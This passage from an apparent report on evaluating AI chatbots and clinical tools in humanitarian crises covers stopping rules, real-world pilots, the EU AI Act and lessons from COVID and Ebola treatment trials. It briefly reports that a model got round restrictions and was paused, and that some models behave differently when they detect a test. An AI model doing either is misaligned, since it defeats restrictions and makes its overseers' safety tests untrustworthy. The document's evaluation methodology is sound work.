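A strict reading of this list would stop many crisis deployments. Nearly everyone in a refugee camp depends on aid, so an agency would have to keep a human alternative open for as long as the system runs. The condition about urgency and cost also means an agency must get its first evidence of benefit from tests that put nobody's aid at risk.

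SAFE AI is voluntary, creates no binding obligations and awards no certificate. Its backers plan an independent audit function but have not yet set one up. The framework also leaves the standard of performance open. The May version's outline of the testing stage calls for tests against performance indicators, relying on "standard software development best practice" and, where applicable, validation by the community. It includes no minimum set of tests and no error rate at which a system fails. One agency could approve a chatbot that gives one dangerous answer in 50, while another allows no more than one in 5,000, and both could say they had followed the framework.

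### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes some similar conditions legally binding. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that triage emergency patients or help public authorities decide who gets essential benefits. A chatbot that only gives directions to a clinic probably isn't high-risk under the Act, although it would be in SAFE AI's top tier.

Article 60 of the EU AI Act lets companies test high-risk systems on real people before selling them, outside the supervised schemes called regulatory sandboxes. The company must send a test plan to the national market surveillance authority, which checks that products comply with the law. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the company may go ahead, unless national law requires explicit permission. The test can last up to six months, and the company can extend it by up to six more. Participants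 must give informed consent under Article 61, with an exception for law enforcement, and may leave at any time without giving a reason. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's recommendations. The company must report any serious incident and either fix the problem immediately or suspend the test.

Some of these conditions are poorly suited to a crisis. A doctor can disregard a triage score, but nobody can undo an evacuation that sent a family down a flooded road.

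Article 46 allows an emergency exception to the rule that high-risk systems must pass a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the Act's requirements, before they go on the market. The European Commission's *Recital 130* justifies the exception on the grounds that getting a new technology quickly may be crucial for people's health and safety. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 46*, an authority may let a system into use before the assessment is finished for exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life and health. The permission lasts for a limited period, and the assessment must be completed without undue delay.

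The authority must still conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, so Article 46 mainly postpones the paperwork. In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities may start without permission and ask for it during or after use. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard the system's outputs, though they may already have acted on many of them. Article 46 treats emergency use as temporary, as WHO's MEURI framework does, but unlike MEURI it does not itself require anyone to study how that use went. The Act separately requires companies to monitor their products.

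The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, and the changes entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. They affect testing and emergency use as follows:

| Provision | What the 2026 amendment did | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Article 60, real-world tests | Extended it from a list of high-risk uses to AI in products such as medical devices | Since 2 August 2026 |
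| Article 60a, tests of AI in other products, including machinery | Added it; member states may allow such tests if they first adopt a framework for them | Once a member state has adopted a framework |
| Article 46, emergency exemption | Left it unchanged | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Main requirements for high-risk systems | Postponed them from August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for AI in products | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products |

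Because of the postponement, Article 46 offers an exemption from an assessment that the Act will not require until December 2027 at the earliest. Companies also have little incentive to request a supervised test under Article 60, because until then the Act lets them launch without one, although other laws, such as those on medical devices, may still stop them. Most refugee camps and disaster zones are outside the EU, where the Act offers people little protection.

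### Conditions written for calmer places

Meeting these conditions takes time and working institutions, both of which are scarce in emergencies. McElhinney and colleagues partly concede this, describing SAFE AI as particularly suited to crises where aid operations are already running and suggesting its use in planning for sudden ones. A two-week assessment is reasonable in a camp that has existed for ten years, but it would finish too late to help people trapped under rubble.

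Van de Poel says that each of his conditions is binding unless a stronger moral reason overrides it, so they are not a checklist. This standard is sensible in ordinary life but too permissive in an emergency, when someone can always point to a stronger reason.

It would be better to consider the time and money each condition requires. Community design and official approval take time, but an agency can do much of this work before a disaster, as CIOMS recommends for study plans. An off switch, a log, an open hotline and staff to follow up with users require money and preparation, but hardly any time once a disaster strikes. An agency with these safeguards could reasonably start small with provisional approval, because it can find out if the approval was a mistake and limit the damage. An agency without them could do neither, so it shouldn't launch until it has them, even if that takes longer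 than the first week.

This still leaves places with no legitimate authority to approve a test. In Sudan, an agency might ask the volunteer networks that coordinate aid, which know the area well but are unelected. Their agreement would be worth having, but it would be a weak substitute for van de Poel's democratic approval.

### Who would press the switch

An organisation that depends on a project will rarely stop it, because the people involved would lose something if it closed. With a chatbot, for example, the staff may have spent years on it, the director may have promised it to a donor, and the supplier may want a success story.

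SAFE AI's separation of builders from approvers helps, but the approving body may be a senior leadership group in the same agency, which could want the project even more than its builders do. MSF's Ethics Review Board is more independent. *Innovations in research ethics governance in humanitarian settings* (Schopper, Dawson and colleagues, 2015) reports that the board's members cannot have a working relationship with MSF during their tenure. But approving a research plan is different from reading a chatbot's error counts every week. Under the EU Act, an outside authority can refuse a test, but if it doesn't respond within a month, the test is usually considered approved.

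Organisations sometimes stop their own systems, as OpenAI did when it paused access to its long-running model after the model got round restrictions. That pause inconvenienced some employees, but closing a chatbot that has replaced a hotline would leave thousands of people with nobody to ask. An agency could keep a bad system running to avoid this, so whoever has the authority to stop the system also needs money set aside to reopen the hotline.

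Large drug trials often have a monitoring committee, independent of the sponsor, that examines results as they come in and can recommend stopping the trial. Aid agencies could have their experts monitor one another's projects in the same way. They could also make the pause automatic, so that it doesn't depend on someone being willing to order it and the project's supporters have to argue for restarting.

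### A stopping rule fixed in advance

An automatic pause needs a stopping rule, which is a written commitment to halt the system if certain things happen. The agency must write it before launch, because afterwards a team can always explain why a bad week was exceptional. For the flood chatbot, the rule would contain:

- a definition of the harm, such as an answer that sends someone into danger or away from urgent care
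- the number of randomly chosen answers that staff check each week, and who checks them
- the number of dangerous answers that triggers a pause
- single events that trigger one immediately, such as a death linked to an answer
- outside changes that do the same, such as a new version of the model or another flood
- who carries out the pause, how quickly, and what users get instead
- who may restart the chatbot, and on what evidence
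- a date on which it closes unless it has shown a stated benefit.

The threshold is a compromise between stopping a good chatbot and missing a bad one. Suppose that the agency tolerates one dangerous answer in 1,000, and that staff check 500 answers a week and pause the chatbot if they find three or more dangerous ones. If *r* is the true rate of dangerous answers, the chance of a pause in any week is

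$$1-\sum_{i=0}^{2}\binom{500}{i}r^i(1-r)^{500-i}$$

If the true rate is the tolerated one, the chance of a pause in any given week is about 1.4%. If the true rate is one in 100, the chance is about 88%, so the rule will probably pause such a chatbot in its first week. But over 26 weeks, a chatbot at the tolerated rate has a 31% chance of at least one needless pause.

An agency with a working hotline can accept that. An agency without one will be tempted to raise the threshold, and if it raises it to five dangerous answers, the chance of catching the bad chatbot in a given week falls to 56%. Even the stricter rule only limits the harm, because if the bad chatbot gives 2,000 answers a week, about 20 of them will be dangerous before staff finish their first weekly check.

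Counting errors also does not identify a chatbot that is harmless but useless, so the rule needs a deadline. If the agency cannot show by then that the chatbot helps people reach care, it should shut the chatbot down and spend the money on the hotline.

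## Whether tests outside the crisis could answer the question

Van de Poel's first condition is to try other reasonable ways of learning before experimenting on society, and CIOMS forbids research in a disaster if researchers could do it elsewhere. If office staff, or volunteers in a quiet city, would run into the same failures as refugees, testing the tool on refugees would be unnecessary, however great the need. Supporters of learning from deployment are partly right when they reply that some failures appear only in real use. But real use can happen outside a crisis, and some of the best evidence for their claim comes from ordinary clinics.

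### The Signpost pilot

Signpost is the IRC's online information service for displaced people. Its moderators, many of whom are also displaced, have guided nearly 591,000 people one to one, according to Annan. They can't keep up when a crisis breaks. Mastercard, which helped fund Signpost's AI work, reports that during the 2023 crisis in Afghanistan one Facebook post brought a team of six moderators 30,000 messages within a month. That is nearly 170 messages a day for each moderator, even if none of them took a day off.

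In 2024, Signpost built a chatbot to draft replies. It searches for relevant passages before it writes, a method called retrieval-augmented generation, and the system then checks the draft against 58 rules. One rule is to discourage self-harm. Another is never to fabricate sources "unless specifically instructed to", which is a strange exception for an aid agency to make.

For six months, moderators and protection officers (staff who look after clients' safety) scored the chatbot's answers in Greece, Italy, El Salvador and Kenya. According to Annan, answers had to be safe, client-centred and trauma-informed, standards that *The Signpost AI Quality Framework* explains. A safe answer protects confidentiality, leaves out opinions and stereotypes, and refers the person to an expert when necessary. A client-centred answer deals with the person's own question in simple language. A trauma-informed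 answer matches the person's tone and includes some psychological first aid, such as telling people that their safety matters.

Signpost's document also includes a fourth standard, managing expectations, because protection officers had noticed the chatbots giving users orders in an authoritative tone. This was a serious fault, since a frightened person might well obey such an order even if the chatbot was wrong. Staff found it just by reading the answers.

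Over the six months, the pass rate rose from 52% to 77%, and staff reported working about 70% faster. But nearly one in four answers still failed, so the IRC had a person check every reply.

The pass rate is hard to interpret as a measure of danger. Some answers may have failed only because they were cold or stiff, while others may have passed despite being wrong. Signpost considered scoring accuracy separately but decided that its four standards covered enough of it, so a kind, clear answer with a clinic's old address could pass if the scorer didn't know the clinic had moved.

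The International Rescue Committee (IRC) still wanted to let AI talk to clients directly. Signpost planned a "go/no-go" framework for 2025, which would use the pilot's failures to decide when the AI should answer and when it should defer to a moderator. The IRC then moved from a general chatbot to agents built for narrower jobs, each with its own safety rules and limits on what it may discuss. It has piloted these agents in eight countries, where they support staff and "in some contexts" deal with users directly. Its account doesn't give their pass rate, so outsiders cannot tell how far above 77% it was when the human check was removed.

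Figures for the AI's reach do not settle this either. *AI that Works for All* (2026), a report by one of Signpost's funders, counts 9,202 people served. Mandefro (2026), in *Harnessing AI for Humanitarian Impact*, reports 1.9 million users for Signpost AI. The two figures almost certainly measure different things, and neither shows how many people got a correct answer.

The pilot is good evidence that staff can find many of a chatbot's faults before anyone depends on it. However, the scorers were experts, who can often fill in what a vague answer leaves out. Clients can't do this, and they may also ask their questions badly.

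### Volunteers with imaginary illnesses

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) studied this problem without any patients. They gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of medical situations from a set of ten. Each person had to say what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, any source they liked.

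Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Users left out details the models needed and did not always take up correct suggestions.

Bean and colleagues also tried the cheaper method of having a language model play the patient, but the simulated patients' results did not predict how badly real people would do. So OpenAI and others are right that benchmarks miss important failures, but the study found these failures by testing healthy volunteers.

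The three models are now old, so the gap may have changed. A newer study, *MentalHospital* (2026), had 12 language models conduct simulated psychiatric interviews and compared them with 14 medical trainees and 8 experts. On objective measures of clinical competence, the trainees beat the strongest specialised medical model by an average of 27 percentage points, and the experts beat it by 37. The best models did better than the experts at expressing empathy and choosing treatment. But the models played the doctor and the patients were simulated, so the study can't show whether ordinary people now benefit more from using a chatbot. Repeating Bean and colleagues' experiment with current models would show this without putting anyone's health at risk.

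Volunteers differ from people in danger. They read a clear description of symptoms, whereas a sick person has to notice the symptoms first. They are also calm, and nothing happens to them if they choose wrongly. It isn't obvious which way this biases the result, because someone whose child is ill may panic but may also ask more questions.

### Past crises and former refugees

Another safe method is replay, running a system on the records of a past crisis and comparing its output with what happened. Forecasts suit this method best. GiveDirectly, which gives money to poor people, uses AI flood predictions to send cash before the water arrives. An analyst could give such a model river and rainfall data up to a past date, then check its forecast against whether the flood came.

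Mandefro reports an accuracy of 83% for GiveDirectly's flood predictions. That figure is hard to interpret on its own, because if floods came in only one week in ten, a model that always predicted no flood would be 90% accurate and useless. In a replay, an analyst could count missed floods and false alarms separately, over many years, without sending any family money at the wrong time.

Replay also works for single questions to a chatbot. Signpost planned to classify its whole archive of past messages with a language model, and it could use the same archive to test draft answers. The evaluators would need to give the chatbot the list of clinics from the day of each message, or they would mark correct answers wrong. They would also need to choose events that are not in the model's training data, because a model trained in 2026 may "predict" a 2024 flood from news reports in that data.

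Conversations are harder to replay. Suppose a woman asked where to find a doctor, and the moderator asked how old her child was. If the chatbot asks about the child's symptoms instead, the archive doesn't contain her reply. Replay also leaves out everyone who never wrote in, and it can't show how people would have reacted to a forecast, for example whether families would have left sooner if they had received cash early.

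Former refugees and aid staff are well placed to supply the missing replies live. The International Rescue Committee describes Maryam, a moderator in Italy who had faced the same difficulties as the people she now advises. An agency could pay people like her to use a new chatbot as they would have in their first week, with an old phone, in their own dialect and with the misunderstandings they had then. The Refugee Solidarity Network (2024) tested a prototype chatbot on asylum questions in several languages, and former asylum seekers would be well suited to testing a tool like that.

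People who have already been through a crisis know too much to test a system as a newcomer would. Someone who has been through an asylum system, for example, knows which office matters and will notice a wrong answer that would fool a newcomer. They also remember the questions they asked, but not the ones they should have asked. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, so good behaviour in a rehearsal may not continue in real use.

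Testers can also collect real questions outside a crisis. GiveDirectly offered 832 people in rural Rwanda a chatbot on WhatsApp alongside its usual cash payments and let them ask anything. Its staff had expected questions about the programme, spending plans and basic business. The pilot produced about 21,000 messages, which are a much better source of test questions than what staff expected people to ask.

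### The Nairobi clinics

The strongest evidence that we can learn something new from live use comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Penda built a tool called AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to read the patient's record as the clinician fills it in. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician may ignore. A red alert covers the screen until the clinician acknowledges it, but the clinician still makes the decision.

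*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the tool in 15 clinics from January to April 2025. Penda gave it to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. The study reports 39,849 visits, although its figures for the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

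In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 10% fewer in choosing tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment than clinicians without it. They avoided one diagnostic error in about every 18 visits. Pairs of doctors who rated the same visit agreed only fairly well about whether there was an error. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

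Korom and colleagues call this a quality improvement study, but an ethics committee approved it. Before the launch, Penda's staff tested the tool extensively and found problems. For example, acknowledging one red alert could set off another before the clinician had finished typing, which led to a frustrating series of pop-ups. Early versions also didn't indicate when the tool had found nothing wrong, so clinicians waited for warnings that never came.

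Three more problems emerged once clinicians were using the tool with patients:

- The tool became very slow when many clinicians used it at once, and its advice arrived too late. Penda rewrote the code to bring the average response below three seconds.
- Some clinicians wrote up their notes afterwards, so a patient might already have collected the medicine before the tool could object to it.
- Clinicians often disregarded red alerts, although Penda's reviewers found the alerts generally sound.

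Penda discovered through shadow running how often clinicians disregarded alerts. AI Consult ran in the background for clinicians without access and recorded the alerts they would have seen. At the start, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, so showing the alerts was making little difference. Penda then arranged coaching from respected colleagues and showed clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

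The tool's effect on care also changed. In the first month, it reduced treatment errors by about 4%, which could have been chance. The 13% reduction came only after the repairs and coaching. If Penda had relied on its offline tests, it would have judged the tool ready while the tool was doing little good.

Some of these problems, however, could have been found without live use. The number of simultaneous requests caused the slowness, and shadow running in every clinic would have produced much the same load. Timestamps in old records might have revealed the late note-taking. Shadow running would not have shown that clinicians disregarded alerts, because they never see the alerts in it. In a simulation they would see the alerts, but they would also know they were being watched and would probably pay more attention than on a busy afternoon.

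### Better notes and patients' health

Doctors who rate notes can't easily distinguish better care from better record-keeping. This matters for AI Consult because the tool prompts clinicians to write down things they may have left out. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

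A more rigorous test of the tool's effect on patients' health began four days after that study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, report a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show that the tool prevents treatment failure.

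Clinicians with the tool again wrote better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases. They got no extra incentives to use the tool this time, which may help explain why good advice did not lead to a measurable benefit. Penda's standards were also already fairly high, so there was less to improve.

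Reviewers attributed no serious harm to the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. If *n* patients use a tool and none of them suffers a certain kind of harm, the highest rate *r* that is still reasonably consistent with this result satisfies

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad r \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With the 4,693 patients analysed in the AI group, *r* is about one in 1,560. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so a tool that caused no serious harm in this trial could still seriously harm around 250 patients a year. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. That is a strong argument for large live studies, but they don't have to take place in a disaster.

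### Which questions need a live crisis

The Penda studies took place in working clinics with electronic records, telephone follow-up and an ethics committee. Kenyan primary care is short of staff and equipment, but these clinics were not in an acute emergency. An agency that has learned all it can from offline tests can therefore often test a system in live use somewhere calmer before it considers deploying it in a crisis. The table shows where the agency could look for answers to common questions about a chatbot or clinical assistant.

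| Question | Where an agency can find the answer |
|---|---|
| Does it invent addresses, give orders or break its own rules? | Staff tests and replay of old questions |
| Does it understand the language people actually use? | Tests with former refugees and other speakers who are now safe |
| Can ordinary people use its answers? | Experiments with volunteers, then supervised use in a calmer place |
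| Will it cope with thousands of messages at once? | Simulated traffic |
| Will tired staff catch its mistakes? | Drafts with deliberate errors, which a second person removes before sending |
| Do clinicians follow its advice, and do patients get better? | Trials in ordinary clinics, if the tool will do similar work there |
| Does its information keep up with a moving front line or flood? | Shadow running during the crisis |
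| What do people in danger do with its answers? | Supervised use during the crisis |

Only the last two questions require a live crisis, and only the last requires people in the crisis to rely on the tool. An agency can test whether a chatbot keeps up with events by having it write hidden answers while moderators reply by hand, then comparing the two sets of answers each evening.

It is harder to learn how people in danger will act on a chatbot's answers without deploying it in a crisis. A family under shelling may set off on the first route the chatbot mentions without reading the warning underneath. People who fear losing their aid may follow advice they know is wrong. Interviews with survivors of earlier crises would help, but most survivors will never have used such a tool.

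A few tools cannot be tested in a calmer setting first. Ordinary clinics rarely need an AI system that helps medics choose whom to treat after a bombing, so a trial in Nairobi would provide little evidence about how well it works. Its developers can still test it through replay and drills with the medics, followed by shadow running. After that, someone has to decide whether to act on its output during a real attack.

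The type of test available also affects which tools get tested. Mandefro, who reviewed 11 AI projects in aid, notes that organisations tend to try AI on well-defined problems, which may make it look more effective than it is. Those problems also suit replay and staff tests. The harder problems involve how people behave under threat, and a pilot small enough to be safe for these will usually be too small to reveal a rare harm. An agency that gets no bad reports from 200 users can't rule out that the tool seriously harms one person in 70.

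## What a deployment without a comparison group can show

Once a tool is in live use, an agency soon has thousands of records of what happened to the people who used it, but without a comparison group it is hard to tell what effect the tool had. Doctors faced the same problem during an Ebola outbreak in the Congolese city of Kikwit, where eight patients received blood from people who had recovered, and seven survived. If each had faced a 70% risk of death, a result at least that good would happen by chance only about once in 775 tries. *Design and analysis considerations in the Ebola_Tx trial evaluating convalescent plasma* notes that it was still unclear whether the transfusions had saved them. For instance, a patient has to live long enough to get a transfusion, and someone who does may already be past the most dangerous days.

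### Why outcomes are not effects

The effect of a tool is the difference between what happened to the people who used it and what would have happened to them without it. Statisticians call the outcome without the tool the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it, so an evaluator has to estimate it from other people or an earlier time.

Other people may be different to begin with. Suppose that 60 of every 100 people who use a camp's chatbot reach a clinic within a day, and that 45 of every 100 non-users do. Let $Y_1$ be the outcome with the chatbot and $Y_0$ the outcome without it, and let *U* stand for users and *N* for non-users. Then

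$$E[Y_1|U]-E[Y_0|N]=E[Y_1-Y_0|U]+\big(E[Y_0|U]-E[Y_0|N]\big)$$

The left side is the 15-point gap the agency sees. On the right, the first term is the chatbot's effect on its users, and the bracket is the gap that would have existed anyway. Users own phones, can read and are well enough to type, so perhaps 55 in 100 would have reached a clinic without the chatbot. In that case, the chatbot accounts for 5 of the 15 points. The agency cannot learn this from the chatbot's logs, which don't record how many users would have reached a clinic without it.

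An earlier period may differ too. Suppose the share of people reaching a clinic was 30%, 36%, 42% and 48% in the four weeks before launch, and 50%, 52%, 54% and 56% in the four weeks after. The average rose from 39% to 53%, which looks like a success. But the share was already rising by six points a week, perhaps because roads were reopening. Had that continued, the average after launch would have been 63%, so the chatbot may have made things worse. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, warn that simple before-and-after comparisons of AI systems can mislead in this way. They recommend at least projecting the earlier trend forward and comparing the results with that. The projection assumes that the trend would have continued, which is a risky assumption when a front line is moving.

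Agencies also lose contact with some users. If an agency tries to follow up 1,000 users, reaches 400, and hears from 360 of them that they got to a clinic, it may report a success rate of 90%. The true figure could be anywhere from 36% to 96%, depending on how many of the other 600 got to one. In a crisis, people are often unreachable because they have fled, lost their phones or died, so those the agency didn't reach probably fared worse than those it did.

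### Blood plasma in the pandemic

In the spring of 2020, doctors had few proven treatments for COVID-19, and plasma from recovered patients looked promising. The United States set up an expanded access programme, which gives patients an unproven treatment outside a trial. The programme had no control group. *Access to and safety of COVID-19 convalescent plasma in the United States* (Senefeld, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) reports that its organisers planned for 5,000 patients. By late August, 2,211 hospitals had enrolled 105,717, of whom 94,287 had received plasma.

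The programme showed that hospitals in every state could deliver plasma, including to many Black and Hispanic patients. It also found that serious reactions followed fewer than 1% of transfusions. Doctors could count these reactions without a control group because they were recognisable and, by definition, began within six hours.

Whether plasma saved lives was another matter. About 25% of the recipients died within 30 days, and nobody could say how many would have died without it. The programme's own figures show how badly a guess could go wrong:

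- Among patients who enrolled in April, 36% died, but among those who enrolled in June, only 22% did. A hospital that had switched on an AI triage system in May could have seen a similar fall and credited the software.
- Among patients who signed their own consent forms, 18% died. Where a relative or other representative had to sign, 42% did. Differences in who receives a treatment can easily be larger than anything the treatment does.
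- Patients on steroids died more often than those not on steroids (28.5% against 23.5%), although randomised trials found that steroids improve survival in severe COVID-19. The likely reason is that doctors gave steroids to sicker patients.

Records were also thinnest when they mattered most, because the organisers shortened the forms during surges to spare overstretched staff.

The organisers had no control group, so they compared recipients with one another. *Passive Immunity Trial for Our Nation (PassITON)* explains that if plasma worked, patients whose plasma happened to contain more antibodies should do better. Among 3,082 patients with suitable data, those who were not on ventilators died less often if their plasma was rich in antibodies. But the stronger plasma was not assigned at random, and the comparison could not show whether strong plasma helped or weak plasma harmed. The US drug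 regulator relied partly on the programme's results when it authorised plasma for emergency use in August 2020.

The British RECOVERY trial settled the question for hospital patients. *Convalescent plasma in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)* reports that doctors at 177 hospital organisations randomly assigned 11,558 patients to usual care with or without plasma. After 28 days, 1,399 of 5,795 patients had died in the plasma group and 1,408 of 5,763 in the usual-care group, or 24% in each. The ratio of the death rates was 1.00, with a plausible range of 0.93 to 1.07. The trial used only plasma rich in antibodies, so weak plasma cannot explain the result. Plasma also showed no benefit in patients who were not on ventilators, the group in which the American data had looked hopeful.

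RECOVERY needed about an eighth as many patients as the American programme had treated. Size still mattered. Ten earlier randomised trials, with 1,495 patients in total, had suggested 23% fewer deaths, but the range of uncertainty included no effect. Adding RECOVERY's results almost eliminated the apparent benefit.

Senefeld and colleagues defend the programme by arguing that trials were running at only a few institutions, so most of its patients could not otherwise have received plasma. That is a fair reply to the criticism that all these patients should have joined trials. But at the start of each wave, hospitals enrolled patients before local supplies were organised. Allocating the first units by lottery would have created a comparison group without denying anyone available plasma.

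### Ebola from West Africa to Congo

The Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 infected at least 28,616 people in West Africa. *Anti-Ebola therapy for patients with Ebola virus disease* (Lee, Adhikari and colleagues, 2019) found that studies of treatments reported on 4.8% of them. Most of these studies were case reports or case series, which describe treated patients without a comparison group. Of the other nine, seven were single-arm studies, in which researchers assigned no one to go without the drug. In six of these, the researchers compared their results with those of whatever other patients they could find. The table shows five of the single-arm studies alongside the epidemic's one randomised trial of a treatment.

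| Treatment and place | Deaths among treated patients | Deaths in comparison group | Who was in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma from survivors, Guinea | 31% of 84 | 38% of 418 | Earlier patients at the same centre |
| Favipiravir, Guinea | 54% of 111 | 58% of 540 | Earlier patients in Guinea |
| Favipiravir, Sierra Leone | 44% of 39 | 65% of 85 | Patients at the same centre in the previous three weeks |
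| Whole blood from survivors, Sierra Leone | 28% of 43 | 44% of 25 | Patients who did not agree to the treatment |
| Brincidofovir, Liberia | All 4 | None | Nobody |
| ZMapp, West Africa and the US | 22% of 36 | 37% of 35 | Patients assigned by chance |

The two studies of favipiravir, an antiviral drug, found differences of 4 and 21 percentage points. The doses differed, but so did the patients and their care, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the gap between the results. Comparisons with earlier patients were especially risky in this epidemic because the death rate fell from about 74% at the start to between 31% and 37% later. An ineffective drug introduced late would therefore have appeared to reduce deaths. Lee and colleagues suggest that earlier detection and better basic care may explain the fall.

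Studies without a comparison group could still rule out a very large benefit. Researchers in Sierra Leone stopped testing a drug called TKM-130803 after 9 of 12 patients died, because the drug was very unlikely to be as effective as they had hoped.

The trial of ZMapp, a mixture of three antibodies, had a proper control group but too few patients. The researchers planned to enrol up to 200 people, but they began in March 2015, when the epidemic was already fading, and enrolled only 72. They calculated a 91.2% probability that ZMapp was better than standard care alone. This was promising but short of the 97.5% they had required in advance, so the epidemic ended without a proven drug.

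When Ebola broke out in eastern Congo in 2018, doctors first gave four experimental treatments under WHO's MEURI framework, as a step towards research. A randomised trial called PALM began four months after the outbreak was declared, according to *The Evolution of Medical Countermeasures for Ebola Virus Disease*. The trial enrolled 681 patients, according to *A randomized, controlled trial of Ebola Virus Disease therapeutics* by Mulangu, Dodd and colleagues. All of them got standard care plus one of four drugs, with ZMapp as the control.

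Of the patients who received the antibody mAb114, 35% died, compared with 50% on ZMapp. The researchers added a mixture called REGN-EB3 to the trial two months late, so they compared it only with ZMapp patients who enrolled from then on. The death rates were 34% on REGN-EB3 and 51% on ZMapp. Remdesivir did no better than ZMapp, with a death rate of 53%. In August 2019 an independent monitoring board recommended giving new patients only mAb114 or REGN-EB3, and US regulators approved both in late 2020, according to *Achievements and Challenges in Therapy and Vaccines Development of Viral Hemorrhagic Fevers*.

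Without its own control group, PALM could have led doctors to the wrong drug. In the West African trial, 22% of patients given ZMapp died, as did 37% of those given standard care alone. The 35% death rate for mAb114 in PALM would have looked considerably worse than the first figure and barely better than the second. It was clear that mAb114 saved lives only because PALM compared it with ZMapp in the same treatment centres over the same months.

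### The dispute over randomising

The researchers who tested favipiravir in Guinea decided against a randomised trial, and *Experimental Treatment with Favipiravir for Ebola Virus Disease (the JIKI Trial)* gives their reasons. They and the care workers thought it would be unethical to give the drug to one member of a family or village and refuse it to another, by a process that very sick and distrustful patients were unlikely to understand. They also feared that a randomised trial would feed the rumours about treatment centres and lead more people to refuse care.

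The objection about families depends on the assumption that the drug was better than nothing, which the trial was meant to test. The fear of driving people away is more serious, because patients who hide at home can infect others, and a trial that led them to hide might cause more deaths than its results could prevent.

Many scientists found the favipiravir results hard to interpret, according to *Discovering Drugs for the Treatment of Ebola Virus*. Even so, in Guinea, every patient in the later ZMapp trial also received favipiravir as part of standard care.

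The disagreement was prominent enough that the US National Academies set up a committee to assess the epidemic's trials, according to *Ethics of randomized trials in a public health emergency* (London, Omotade and colleagues, 2018). The National Academies' *New Report Outlines How to Improve the Speed, Effectiveness of Clinical Trials* (2017) calls for stronger research capacity in low-income countries, work with affected communities, and safety trials before an epidemic hits. Others remained divided. One article that Bruno and Haar reviewed calls randomised trials the most ethical way to do research in a humanitarian crisis, while another argues for less stringent designs.

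PALM partly met the objection about families, because relatives might get different drugs but none of them got only standard care. As a result, it could not show whether ZMapp or remdesivir was better than no drug at all. PALM also showed that a randomised trial can be carried out in very bad conditions. NIH's *Investigational Drugs Reduce Risk of Death from Ebola Virus Disease* (2019) reports that the treatment centres had an unstable power supply and had to evacuate staff and patients after violent attacks. PALM doesn't prove that Guinea could have done the same in 2014, when treatment centres were overwhelmed and had no earlier trials to build on.

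Randomising access to an AI system should usually be easier to justify than randomising access to an Ebola drug. With a chatbot, for example, people who don't get it can still use the hotline, and families who do can share what they learn. But this sharing makes the two groups more alike, so comparing them understates the chatbot's effect.

### When nobody reports any harm

Suppose a chatbot has held 3,000 conversations and nobody has reported a serious harm. By the rule that applied to the Nairobi trial, the harm rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, or one in 1,000 here. If a chatbot with that rate held one conversation with each of the nearly 591,000 people Signpost has guided, it would seriously harm about 591 of them.

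Even this assumes that the agency hears of every harm. Let *d* be the chance that a harm comes to its attention. The highest harm rate *r* that is still reasonably consistent with no reports then satisfies

$$(1-rd)^n=0.05,\quad\text{so}\quad r\approx\frac{3}{nd}$$

If the agency hears of one harm in ten, *d* is 0.1 and *r* rises to one in 100, or 5,910 people at Signpost's scale. If it never hears of a kind of harm, because the people who were given wrong directions died, the lack of reports puts no upper limit on its rate.

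The calculation makes other assumptions that often fail in a crisis:

- It treats each conversation as a separate test. But when a clinic closes, everyone who asks about it that day gets the same wrong answer. If harm depends on what changed that day, 3,000 conversations over 20 days are closer to 20 tests, and there could be a bad day about once a week.
- It assumes a constant risk. A new version of the model or a new offensive can change the risk overnight, and the earlier conversations then say little about the next one.
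- It assumes that future users will resemble past ones. The first users of a chatbot tend to have good phones and speak a common language, while those who come later may not.

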